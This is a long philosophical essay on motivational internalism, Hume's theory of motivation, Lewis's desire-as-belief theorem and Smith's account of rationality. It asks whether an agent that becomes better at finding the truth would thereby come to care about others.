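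Svavarsdóttir (2001), replying to critics of her 1999 article "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation", accepts much of the picture Smith attacks. She thinks that a desire to be moral makes moral judgements motivating, and that this desire is contingent. Even a fully rational agent that deliberates correctly might lack it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she takes the desire to cover what is kind, fair, honest and so on. It can lead a person from judging that she ought to help to wanting to help without her ever thinking "it's the right thing to do".

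Wallace (2001) agrees that this answers Smith but argues that Svavarsdóttir's account makes morality a fetish in another way. He says it treats the desire to be moral as an optional extra, like a taste for clams, and doesn't show that morality deserves our interest. Svavarsdóttir answers that a theory of what moves people shouldn't be expected to show whether they are right to be moved. This is fair, and Wallace's complaint amounts to a demand for an account of moral reasons. But his comparison should worry anyone who hoped that truth-seeking would lead to care, because an agent can know everything about clams without acquiring a taste for them.

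David Copp explains Smith's friend differently. A good person might just be disposed to form an immediate desire to do whatever she judges right, without deriving it from a general desire to do right. Copp and James Dreier have also suggested that she might desire to want, for its own sake, whatever is right. Once convinced that she ought to do more for her family, she would come to want this directly, which is hardly fetishistic. Kauppinen finds this the most promising explanation of its type, but doubts that every moral person has such an elaborate desire.

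Kauppinen's own answer separates moral beliefs from moral intuitions, by which he means emotional appearances of right and wrong. An intuition can persist against a belief, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. A convinced utilitarian may believe that a doctor should kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others, yet the killing may still seem horribly wrong to him. Kauppinen thinks that intuitions motivate people by themselves and that moral beliefs do not. If the arguments that won over Smith's friend worked by changing how cases seemed to him, that change in intuition caused both his new belief and his new motive, which is why they changed together.

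Kauppinen also imagines Frank, who has no moral intuitions and takes his moral beliefs from a friend he trusts. When the friend tells him that utilitarianism is false, Frank changes his conduct, and the natural explanation is that he wants to do whatever is right. An agent that learned morality purely by inquiry, without any feelings about it, would be in Frank's position. If it also lacked his desire to do what is right, it would hold the same moral beliefs but not act on them.

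A simpler reply is that good people have many overlapping motives, such as kindness, respect and a wish to be able to justify what they do. Faraci and McPherson think these motives explain both why moral judgments motivate people and why they sometimes don't. Vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated to be, and the philosophers often believe them. It is hard to feel much about distant animals, or to feel that drinking milk is wrong, so the usual motives are missing.

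These replies leave Smith's argument with little force beyond human beings, though they don't refute internalism. We would expect reliable changes of motive in creatures with our sympathies and upbringing even if moral judgements could not motivate by themselves.

### Patrick and Virginia

The best-known objection to internalism is that amoralists seem possible. Bromwich (2013) describes internalism as rooted in common sense but in tension with another part of ordinary moral experience, since we seem to meet such people. In Svavarsdóttir's example, which Johnson (2001) retells, Virginia asks a man called Patrick to help victims of political persecution. He agrees that it would be right to help but doesn't care, and he isn't lying, confused or weak-willed.

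R. M. Hare explained such cases by saying that the amoralist uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong. People do sometimes use moral words this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence tells the judge that what he did was "wrong". But according to Wallace, Svavarsdóttir thinks this is an unnatural way to understand a moral cynic like Patrick, who seems to be agreeing with Virginia, not reporting her opinion. He might even be the only person in town who thinks it wrong to eat meat, having worked out the arguments for himself while continuing to eat it. He could hardly then be reporting what other people thought.

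Smith prefers to deny that amoralists have fully mastered moral concepts. He compares them to a woman, blind from birth, who uses colour words reliably because a machine lets her feel on her skin which wavelengths an object reflects. She can sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones as well as anyone, but we may hesitate to say that she has our concept of red. Smith thinks that someone who sorts actions into right and wrong just as reliably, without being moved, likewise hasn't fully mastered our concept of rightness. The comparison shows that skill in applying a word does not obviously amount to full understanding, but it doesn't show that motivation is what Patrick's understanding lacks. Critics have found both this reply and Hare's ad hoc.

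Internalists can instead say that Patrick does care a little, but too weakly for anyone to notice. Zangwill, whose essay is reviewed in Sharadin's *Motivational Internalism* (2015), considers this reply for mercenaries who seem indifferent to morality, and compares it to a first-year student's insistence that everyone is selfish deep down. Eggers would answer that it is at least hard to prove that such a motive is absent. He is right, but that difficulty is not evidence that the motive exists.

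Svavarsdóttir argues that Patrick's case puts the burden of proof on internalists, though she does not claim that it refutes internalism. Externalists can readily explain his behaviour by saying that he believes he ought to help but lacks the desire to be moral. Internalists reject this explanation as incoherent, so they need to give a reason. They can't just appeal to internalism as a truth about moral concepts, because that is what externalists dispute.

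Johnson replies that we should look at Virginia instead. After Patrick has agreed with her, she will probably go on to describe the cruelty and degradation in more and more detail. Johnson thinks this makes sense only if she takes moral considerations to have motivating power of their own. If she thought they moved only people who wanted to be moral, she would have no reason to keep arguing with him. Svavarsdóttir suspects that many of us would give up on Patrick, and says that Virginia may be hoping he will connect emotionally with the victims' situation. This explanation seems better, because Virginia mostly adds information about the victims, and hearing how a prisoner lost his fingers might stir someone who had shrugged at the word "unjust". If so, Patrick is moved by pity, which he felt only after he had accepted the moral judgement.

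Wallace distinguishes two versions of Patrick. The first thinks that his obligation gives him a strong reason to help but has no wish to, perhaps because he is depressed. The second accepts that he is morally obliged to help but denies that moral obligations give him any reason to act. The second is easier to imagine, because his lack of motivation fits his view of his reasons. Faraci and McPherson similarly separate what one *morally* ought to do from what one ought to do all things considered. It is much harder to imagine someone unmoved by her own judgment of what she ought to do all things considered. But the villagers can't rely on this, because an agent may conclude that it morally ought to warn them and that, all things considered, it ought not to get involved.

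### Dung's objection and a dilemma

Dung argues that even if internalists are right that Patrick, as Svavarsdóttir describes him, is impossible, this doesn't rule out an intelligent agent that does terrible things. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives good ethical advice and has no wish to behave morally. They only deny that he makes genuine moral judgements. Internalism also allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the superintelligence didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

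His objection leads to a dilemma about what it takes to make a moral judgement. Suppose knowledge and skill are enough, so that anyone who can tell right from wrong in new cases, explain the difference and answer objections is making moral judgements. A sufficiently capable truth-seeker could presumably do all this, if there are moral truths to find, so the access premise looks plausible. But Patrick can do it too, so an amoralist seems possible after all, and the motivation premise looks false.

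Now suppose that moral judgement requires being moved, as well as knowledge and skill. The motivation premise is then secure, because we don't call anything a moral judgement unless it motivates. But the access premise becomes doubtful. However much an agent knows about the well, the villagers and the arguments of moral philosophers, we can't conclude that it judges that it ought to warn them until we know whether it is moved, which is what we hoped to learn from its judgement.

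The argument from knowledge to care can seem stronger than it is if "believes that it ought" shifts in meaning from a state that a capable agent would obviously achieve to one that obviously motivates. John Mumm's view, as Sharadin describes it, avoids the dispute about what the phrase means. Mumm counts an amoralist's moral judgements as real but second-class, because they don't serve the purpose of moral judgements, which is to help people coordinate their feelings and actions. Capability might then guarantee second-class judgements but not the first-class ones that the villagers need an agent to make.

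The best internalist answer is that being moved is part of fully understanding what "ought" means. An indifferent agent would then be missing some of the truth, and an extremely good truth-seeker would not be indifferent. Kauppinen's distinction between transparent and opaque moral beliefs helps explain how this could work. Someone can believe that a ball is spherical while drawing only a few of the conclusions that follow. Likewise, Kauppinen thinks a person can really believe that she ought to help, but hold that belief opaquely, without grasping what it commits her to. According to Smith, what I ought to do is what a fully informed and coherent version of me would want me to do. Someone who understands this and is coherent will want to do what she believes she ought to do. Kauppinen has a different account of what "ought" means, but agrees that a person with transparent moral beliefs is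 either motivated to act on them or irrational.

This answer is attractive because capable agents should be good at making opaque beliefs transparent. A truth-seeker that can draw every conclusion from a ball's being spherical might be expected to do the same with "ought". But an agent that concludes its ideal self would want it to warn the villagers must still bring its own desires into line with that conclusion before it is motivated to warn them. This last step requires a disposition to adjust its desires to such conclusions, which is a motivational property rather than an epistemic one. If we count this disposition as part of "full understanding", we only move the bridging premise into the definition, and being good at finding things out no longer shows that an agent has full understanding.

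An internalist may object that this takes too narrow a view of understanding. The blind woman with the machine passes every sorting test but doesn't understand red, and the indifferent agent might lack something just as real. Even if so, getting better at what they can already do wouldn't supply what is missing. The woman could learn to distinguish wavelengths far more finely than any painter and still not see. Similarly, an agent that got better at moral philosophy could improve its answers without coming any closer to being moved by them.

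A truth-seeker that *wanted* to understand everything would have a reason to become moral if it suspected that only those who care about others fully understand "ought". It might try to make itself care, as a blind scientist might have an operation in order to see colours. Curiosity could then lead to moral care, but the change might be temporary, because the truth-seeker could stop itself caring once it had learned what caring is like.

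## Whether a moral belief can motivate without a desire

Internalists think that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. David Hume agreed, and used this as a premise to argue that moral judgements do not come from reasoning. If his argument works, an agent could become extremely good at reasoning without reaching any moral judgements through it.

### Hume's argument

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), opposes the common idea that reason and passion compete to control us. He thinks reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or infers causes and effects from experience. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to settle his debts, and the total would not interest him otherwise. A cook who learns that a stove is hot keeps her hand away because she dislikes pain. In both cases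 the motive comes from something the person already wanted or feared. Hume repeats the point in his later dissertation on the passions, writing that abstract relations of ideas "are the object of curiosity, not of volition". He adds that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion cannot move us, whether we know them or not. The contamination of the well is such a fact for the indifferent agent.

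Hume completes the argument later in the *Treatise*, when he turns to morality. Morals, he says, "excite passions, and produce or prevent actions". Reason alone does neither, he argues, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. He thought the only way to avoid this result was to deny that reason is inactive, and his opponents have mostly denied it.

Hume's opponents have some grounds for complaint. He shows quite persuasively that arithmetic and causal reasoning motivate nobody without a desire. But his opponents think reasoning can also show people what they ought to do, and he can't prove that beliefs of this kind are inert by examining other kinds. He would answer that no such reasoning exists, because all reasoning concerns either relations of ideas or matters of fact, and he thought "ought" concerned neither. He may be right, but his argument then depends mostly on this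 further claim, which someone can reject while accepting everything he says about arithmetic and causal reasoning.

Present-day Humeans usually talk about beliefs and desires rather than reason and passion, and *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* concludes that Hume has no place in their debate. Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides the theory into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, but no other mental state. The second is that reasoning can change someone's desires only if a desire is among its premises. The second claim matters more for a truth-seeker, because it implies that the indifferent agent could reason for ever from what it knows about the well and never come to want to warn anyone, unless it started with some desire that a warning would serve.

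The Humean theory is about what moves people, not what should move them. Lecture notes on Smith from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the difference with someone standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the other person and believes that standing on the foot does so. According to the Humean theory, every motivating reason consists of a desire and a belief like these. A Humean can therefore agree that there is an excellent reason to warn the villagers and still think that it will not move the indifferent agent.

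### Three ways out

Smith's "moral problem" is that moral judgements seem to be beliefs and seem to motivate necessarily, but on the Humean theory no belief motivates by itself. Whether greater knowledge could lead an agent to care about others depends heavily on which of these three claims we reject.

Non-cognitivists treat moral judgements as attitudes rather than beliefs. This makes it easy to see why the judgements motivate, but it also means that an agent might have every true belief and still make no moral judgements. A defender of the argument could insist that any sufficiently capable agent would come to have the right attitudes, but this is very close to the conclusion she was trying to prove.

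Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If they are right, the argument needs the further premise that every capable truth-seeker has a suitable desire, such as the desire to be moral that Svavarsdóttir describes.

Anti-Humeans think that some beliefs motivate by themselves, or produce the desires that do. The argument from knowledge to care needs this way out. If moral beliefs have this power, an agent that had never cared about anyone could acquire a moral belief by inquiry, and a motive would come with it. (Smith himself tried to keep a version of all three claims by connecting moral judgement with full rationality.)

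### The case for the Humean theory

People with the same moral beliefs often seem to differ in what they want. Two people may both believe that they have a duty to contribute to famine relief, and only one may feel any inclination to write a cheque to Oxfam. Humeans say that both would feel it if the belief were enough to motivate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russ Shafer-Landau answers that the two may differ in some other belief, or that one of them has a competing motive which overrides the moral one. This makes the anti-Humean view consistent with such cases but hard to test, because almost everyone who keeps her money has some other use for it. A competing motive also better explains why someone doesn't write the cheque than why she feels no inclination to.

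Another argument relies on Bernard Williams's view that a person's reasons depend on her existing motives. If he is right, anyone who correctly judges that she has a reason to keep a promise must already have a relevant desire, so her belief doesn't need to produce one. Shafer-Landau replies that someone can judge that it would be right to keep a promise without judging that she has a reason to keep it. She may never have thought about the connection, or may wrongly believe there isn't one.

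The most sophisticated argument uses direction of fit. Smith argues that anyone who is motivated has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to change to match. Any such state is a desire, so anyone who is motivated has a desire. An anti-Humean might accept this and say that the desire is also a belief. Smith's account of how beliefs and desires behave seems to rule this out. Someone who discovers that nobody has warned the villagers would lose the belief that they had been warned but not the desire that they be warned, and one state can't both disappear and persist.

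Margaret Little replied in 1997 that a single state could be both a belief and a desire if the two were directed at different propositions. It might be a belief that the villagers *ought* to be warned and a desire that they *be* warned. The discovery that nobody has warned them is no evidence against the claim that somebody ought to, so it does not make the belief disappear. Evidence that the well is clean would tend to remove both the belief and the desire, as it should if they are the same state. Philosophers sometimes call such states "besires".

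Little's reply shows that besires are coherent, but not that anyone has them. Smith's main objection is that a person can have the belief without the desire. The depressed man who has no inclination to ring his sister seems to have kept the belief and lost the desire, so they look like two states that usually occur together. Little and others can answer that he no longer sees his sister's situation as he used to, and has only something resembling his earlier belief. This is sometimes true of depressed people, but there seems to be no independent reason to think it always is.

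The argument from knowledge to care needs more than the possibility of besires, which are single states that are both beliefs and desires. Even if some agents have besires about what they ought to do, others might have plain beliefs with the same content. A truth-seeker can be right about morality with only the plain belief. The argument works only if plain moral beliefs are impossible, or if a capable agent cannot hold one without also forming the matching besire.

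### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) accepts that everyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do what she does, but denies that this desire must be the source of her motivation. Some desires, like hunger, just come over us, and Nagel calls these unmotivated. He calls desires motivated when we arrive at them by deciding and deliberating. A woman who has just had a large dinner may pack a sandwich because she knows she will be hungry on tomorrow's train. She wants to pack it, but on Nagel's view she wants to because she sees that tomorrow's hunger gives her a reason, and her desire need not have come from an earlier one.

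A Humean will say that someone who acts now to avoid future hunger already had a standing desire not to go hungry. This explains her behaviour, but Nagel would ask why we should believe she had that desire, unless we already assume that every action needs one. The Humean can point to Parfit's man who is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday, and say that he knows the pain is coming but has no desire to avoid it. Nagel could agree that the man is unmoved and add that he is failing to respond to a reason. Describing such people more carefully won't settle the dispute, because each side can describe all of them in its own terms.

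John McDowell ties the motive to a special way of seeing a situation. Suppose two nurses notice that a patient is frightened. One sits down with him, while the other records his pulse and leaves. A Humean would naturally say that they have the same belief but different desires. McDowell would say that the kind nurse has a conception of the situation that the other lacks, in which the patient's fear calls for a response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Little think that moral beliefs motivate only if they belong to a fuller conception of the situation and of how to live, so anyone who is not moved has failed to understand something.

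If McDowell is right, the indifferent agent at the well has a gap in its knowledge. But he follows Aristotle in thinking that people learn to see situations this way through a good upbringing. Getting better at inquiry in general doesn't teach this skill, and the other nurse might be a much better diagnostician. A truth-seeker that began without kindness would need some way to acquire the conception, and McDowell's view gives no reason to expect that chemistry, psychology or even moral philosophy would provide it.

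Shafer-Landau defends a simpler view by appealing to experience. If we ask someone why she resisted a strong temptation, she will probably say that she thought it was the right thing to do, and won't mention a desire. He also describes a woman who convinces herself, wrongly, that she wants to be a lawyer. She enrols in law school, finds herself unmotivated by the work, and leaves after discovering what she really enjoys during a summer as a carpenter. Shafer-Landau thinks a belief must have motivated her to enrol, since she never had the desire. Humeans answer that people are notoriously unreliable about their own motives. She may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or she may have wanted to please her parents.

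The Humean explanation seems at least as good as Shafer-Landau's. Even if he is right that her belief about her career moved her without any desire, this is one case of one human being. It would refute the Humean theory, since that theory is about every belief, but it would not support the motivation premise's claim about every agent. Michael Huemer, who also rejects the Humean theory, contrasts appetites such as hunger with the motives of someone who acts because she judges that something is good or right. But we know this contrast from creatures who had appetites and attachments before they made any judgements.

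Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988) gives the anti-Humean a good example. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. Your belief seems to have moved you against everything you wanted. Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others are cold. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm and your desire for the department to hire the best candidate is cold, but both are desires and either can move you. Hume similarly said that what people commonly call reason in such cases is really a general and calm passion.

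Cold desires make the Humean theory easier to defend, perhaps too easy. If any state that moves someone counts as a desire, no one could act without a desire, and anti-Humeans can accept that. They can still say that some desires *are* beliefs, or at least that a belief about what is good necessarily comes with a corresponding desire. For example, your cold desire to hire Meane might just be your belief that hiring him would be good.

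### Lewis's theorem

Lewis tried to show that a precise version of this idea contradicts the standard theory of rational belief. Let *C* be an agent's credences, and let *V*(A) be how much it values A's being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, for every proposition A and every rational agent,

*V*(A) = *C*(A is good).

If an agent is 70% sure that warning the villagers would be good, it would value a warning at 0.7. If "good" means morally good all things considered, the thesis would supply both the motivation premise and the strength premise of the argument from knowledge to care, because a rational agent could not have a stronger desire unless its beliefs about the good matched it.

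Lewis also assumes that learning that A is true does not change how much an agent values A. Later writers call this assumption Invariance, and there is a good reason to accept it. To work out how valuable it would be for the villagers to be warned, an agent averages the values of the ways the world might be, weighting each by how likely it is *given* a warning. Learning that the villagers have been warned does not change these weights, so the average stays the same.

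The contradiction takes a few steps. When an agent learns A, its credence that A is good changes from *C*(A is good) to *C*(A is good | A), the credence it previously had that A was good on the supposition that A was true. According to desire-as-belief, the value of A was equal to the old credence before the agent learned A, and is equal to the new one afterwards. By Invariance, the value has not changed. It follows that

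*C*(A is good | A) = *C*(A is good).

In other words, "A" and "A is good" are probabilistically independent. Since the thesis covers every rational agent, they must be independent under every credence function a rational agent could have. But they can't be, because even if they are independent under an agent's initial credences, they can stop being independent when the agent learns something.

Let A be the claim that the villagers have been warned. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in the claim that a warning is good, and treats the two claims as independent. A reliable informant then tells the agent only that at least one of them is true.

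| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Warned, and a warning is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Warned, and a warning is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not warned, and a warning is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not warned, and a warning is not good | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent's credence that a warning is good has risen to 2/3. But the villagers have been warned in two of the remaining possibilities, and a warning is good in only one of those, so the agent's credence that a warning is good *given* that they have been warned is still 1/2. By desire-as-belief, the agent now values a warning at 2/3 but would value it at 1/2 if it learned that the villagers had been warned, which violates invariance.

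The gap is larger if both credences start at 0.1, because the informant's message then raises the credence that a warning is good to about 0.53, while the conditional credence remains 0.1. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that gaps of this kind defeat even the weaker thesis that desire *roughly* matches belief about the good.

The proof depends on these assumptions:

1. Desire-as-belief is true of every rational agent, before and after it learns something.
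2. "A is good" picks out the same proposition throughout.
3. Invariance is true.
4. Rational agents update by Bayes's rule, and could learn "A, or A is good" without learning anything more.
5. The agent gives some credence to each of the four possibilities.

Critics have attacked all of these except the last, which is hard to deny. Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the thesis would be in serious trouble if it could survive only by completely excluding one of the four possibilities.

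### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, accept the mathematics but argue that Invariance is plausible only when "A" and "A is good" are independent. The informant's message that at least one of the two claims is true makes them dependent. If the agent then learns that the villagers have been warned, it becomes less likely that a warning is good, because the warning alone is enough to make the message true. We should therefore expect the value the agent places on a warning to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

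They also describe agents that satisfy both desire-as-belief and Invariance. They divide each possible world into a factual part, such as who drinks from which well, and an evaluative part, such as whether that is good, and let the probability of the world be the product of the probabilities of the two parts. Learning a pure fact then never changes a purely evaluative credence, so the clash, which arose from a message that mixed fact and value, doesn't occur as long as the agent learns only facts. This makes desire-as-belief consistent, but it gives little support to the hope that factual discoveries will make an agent care. Such an agent could learn every scientific fact without changing its mind about which complete factual situations are good, like the coherent Caligula, whose credence that suffering is bad stayed at 0.01 after a lifetime of observation.

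Williams doubts that a rational agent could learn only that A is true or good without changing any of its other views about what is good. Williams is less hopeful about another way to avoid the contradictions, proposed by Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek, which is to measure desire with causal decision theory. This theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Williams argues that similar contradictions arise in several versions of causal decision theory, and that the version which avoids them has other problems.

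Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance altogether. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's desirability is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day isn't very excited to hear that she will, and once she is certain, it is no news at all. So the desirability of a good thing falls to neutral as she becomes sure of it. This is a fair criticism of Lewis's use of Jeffrey, but Bradley and Stefánsson themselves attribute the fall to the scale on which we measure desirability. The agent still ranks the possible worlds in the same order. Williams gives the proof on a scale that keeps each world's value fixed, and Invariance then follows. Their criticism therefore shows that the theorem needs a particular way of measuring desire, but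 not that there is anything wrong with that way. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995) also relies on Invariance for the negative result stated in its title.

Bradley and Stefánsson think that the simple thesis is false anyway. Suppose that two of your friends, whom you like equally, fall off a boat. You are 95% sure that it would be good to save either one, so desire-as-belief implies that you value each rescue at 0.95. Most people would find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. But then the value of saving both would be 1.9, and no credence can be higher than 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends were in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any one of them could be at most 1/6. The problem arises because the simple thesis treats goodness as all or nothing, so it can't distinguish being very sure that something is good from being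 sure that it is very good.

Hájek and Pettit look for a way out by dropping the assumption that "A is good" always picks out the same proposition. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, the proposition can change whenever the agent learns something, in just the way needed to preserve the match between desire and belief. Lewis thought this victory was too easy for an anti-Humean to celebrate. Hájek and Pettit answer that it is still a victory, and that several respectable theories of value do make goodness depend on the agent in this way. But the existence premise requires moral truths that bind an agent whatever it wants. If goodness varies with what is in the agent's mind, a cruel agent's desires might perfectly match its true beliefs about what is good.

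Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, changes the thesis so that the value of A equals the agent's credence that A is good *given* A. In the example, this credence was 1/2 both before and after the informant spoke, so there is no contradiction. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that a supporter of the original thesis should have accepted something like this all along. He derives from it that an agent's credence in "A is good" must always equal its credence that something good is the case, given A. Lewis had argued earlier that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but Campbell regards that result as controversial.

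As Campbell reconstructs it, Lewis replied to Price that the new thesis is consistent but is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Lewis took it to mean that an agent values A exactly as much as it expects something objectively good to happen if A is true. Any two rational agents who started with the same credences and had the same evidence would then want the same things. Lewis did not try to refute this view, and Campbell supposes that he thought it had no real chance of being true. But the argument from knowledge to care needs something very like it. If all rational agents measured value by the same objective good, and that good included the villagers' welfare, an agent that found this out would have to want them to be safe. Campbell avoids Lewis's answer by allowing each agent its own standard of goodness, so that two agents could agree about all the facts and still want different things.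 That is enough to defend the consistency of anti-Humeanism, but it does not support the argument from knowledge to care, because the agent at the well could have a standard that gives no weight to the villagers' welfare.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed a replacement that allows for degrees of goodness. A rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. To calculate the expected goodness of A, we multiply each degree of goodness that the world might have if A were true by the credence that the world would be that good given A, and add up the results. In the well example, suppose that a warning makes the world better by 9 if the water is contaminated (the benefit of 10 minus the downside of 1) and worse by 1 if it is not. If the credence that the water is contaminated is 0.9, the warning's expected goodness is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8,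 the same value that the caring agent placed on it.

Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory, and he thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. The two sides disagree about what makes a world good. An anti-Humean can say that the villagers' survival is good whatever anyone wants, so an agent that knows this but values a warning at −1 is irrational. A Humean thinks that goodness ultimately depends on people's desires. If it depends on the agent's own desires, a warning has an expected goodness of −1 for the indifferent agent, and the agent is rational to value it at −1.

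Given his other assumptions, Lewis's theorem rules out a simple and exact equation between desire and belief. It doesn't show that moral beliefs never produce desires, since an anti-Humean need not think that the strength of a desire always equals a credence. A proof that the equation was true would not have refuted the Humean theory either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the equation applies to rational agents, and quote Smith's remark that a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. Such a Humean would say that an agent is irrational if it believes it ought to warn the villagers but has no desire to, even though the belief alone could not have motivated it. Decision theory can't settle whether this is right, because the caring agent and the indifferent agent both maximise expected value.

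## Whether full rationality includes moral motivation

Some philosophers think rationality demands more than maximising expected value. If full rationality includes wanting the villagers at the well to be safe, a fully rational agent would care about them, even if there were no mind-independent moral facts.

### The advice of one's ideal self

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that what someone has reason to do is what a fully rational version of herself would want her to do, which may differ from what that version would do. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, illustrates the difference with a man who wants only pleasure and must choose between a chocolate and an apple. The apple would give him more pleasure in the long run, and his fully rational self would eat it. But the real man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only by causing himself pain. If the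 pain would be great enough, his fully rational self would not want him to choose the apple.

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. According to *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999), a fully rational agent on this account has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes finding the means to one's ends and vividly imagining the options. Smith added that the agent's desires should form a coherent and unified set. Suppose a teacher wants all her pupils to do well except those who sit by the window, and can give no reason for the exception. Her desires would be more coherent if she dropped the exception.

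None of these conditions includes kindness, so they don't make rational agents kind by definition. They may not lead to kindness either, because people start with different desires and their ideal selves might also end up with different ones. Smith therefore claimed that all fully rational agents would *converge*, meaning that they would all want the same things in any situation. He thought that without this convergence, nobody would have any normative reasons.

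The claim covers all possible agents, not just actual ones. If all actual people happened to want nothing but pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, and other possible agents would have different reasons. If Smith is right, and the desires that agents converge on include concern for others, the indifferent agent's ideal self wants it to warn the villagers. An agent that became fully rational would then want this too.

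Perhaps, though, a fully rational agent would want the villagers warned *because* there is a reason to warn them, in which case its wanting this can't be why there is a reason. *Swimming Upstream* argues that Smith's attempt to explain reasons in terms of rationality fails. If it fails, an agent's care would still follow from its rationality, but realists would again have to show that there was a reason to care and that reasoning could find it.

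### Williams on internal reasons

Williams accepted something close to Smith's account of deliberation but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her "subjective motivational set", which includes her desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional reaction. She can still want to do something that she has no reason to do. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. He has no reason to drink the petrol, since he would not want to if he knew what it was.

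Williams was opposing Kant. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Kant thought that we can know what is right through pure reason, and that this knowledge is enough to give us a reason to do it. Williams called reasons of this kind, which do not depend on a person's existing motives, "external reasons" and argued that there are none.

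Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams accepts that Owen might come to believe that the family tradition gives him a reason to enlist, and that this belief might move him, but he asks what could make it true. On one reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), a reason for Owen to enlist must be something that would explain his enlisting if he deliberated soundly. If the tradition itself does not move him, only his belief that it gives him a reason could explain his enlisting, and that belief is false.

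Williams's view, if correct, counts against the hope that accuracy will lead to care. The indifferent agent might warn the villagers if it came to believe that their danger gave it a reason to. But on his view this belief would be false, so the better the agent was at finding the truth, the less likely it would be to hold it.

The argument depends on the idea that a reason for acting explains what someone would do under certain conditions, and this is open to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a reason might instead explain why an action is good to do. The arsenic in the well seems to explain why a warning would be good, whether or not the arsenic could ever motivate the agent that has to give the warning.

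Williams also has to account for blame. Most of us would blame the agent for keeping quiet, and it seems unfair to blame someone for not doing what she had no reason to do. He suggests that blame can sometimes supply the missing reason. A careless driver who wants other people's respect has a reason to slow down once they make clear they will think badly of him if he doesn't. This describes much of ordinary moral life, but it relies on the driver's wish for respect, so blame would not give a reason to an agent that did not care what anyone thought of it.

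### Whether rational agents would converge

Richard Joyce accepts Smith's analysis of reasons but not his claim about convergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce thinks the desires an agent would end up with depend on the ones it started with. This is plausible because the coherent Caligula could satisfy all of Smith's conditions and still want to torture people.

As some evidence on the other side, Smith argued that moral argument tends to produce agreement, even about questions that once seemed hopeless. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on truths that reasoning can discover. Sobel answers that much of this agreement came about in other ways. The people who lost the arguments were often in no position to object, and the winners often relied on religious authority or on a moral vocabulary that both sides already shared. To support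 Smith's claim, history would have to contain cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Sobel adds that even agreement among all human beings would not be enough, since we could not "make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

Sobel also denies that reasons require rational agents' desires to converge. I like chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and that seems enough to give me a reason to choose it, whatever other rational beings want. On Smith's view, if rational agents' desires did not converge, I would have no reason to choose the chocolate, and no reason to avoid pain either. Sobel finds this "difficult to take seriously".

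Smith accommodates differences in taste by counting a person's preferences as part of her situation. He preferred beer to wine, but he could agree that anyone who preferred wine had a reason to go to a good wine bar. Rational agents can therefore have different tastes and still agree about what to do in each situation. But Sobel points out that this doesn't work for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach, but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Smith's rational agents would have to agree on which of their preferences were ideals and share the same ideals, including personal ones, such as a resolution to dress well even on days when one would rather not bother.

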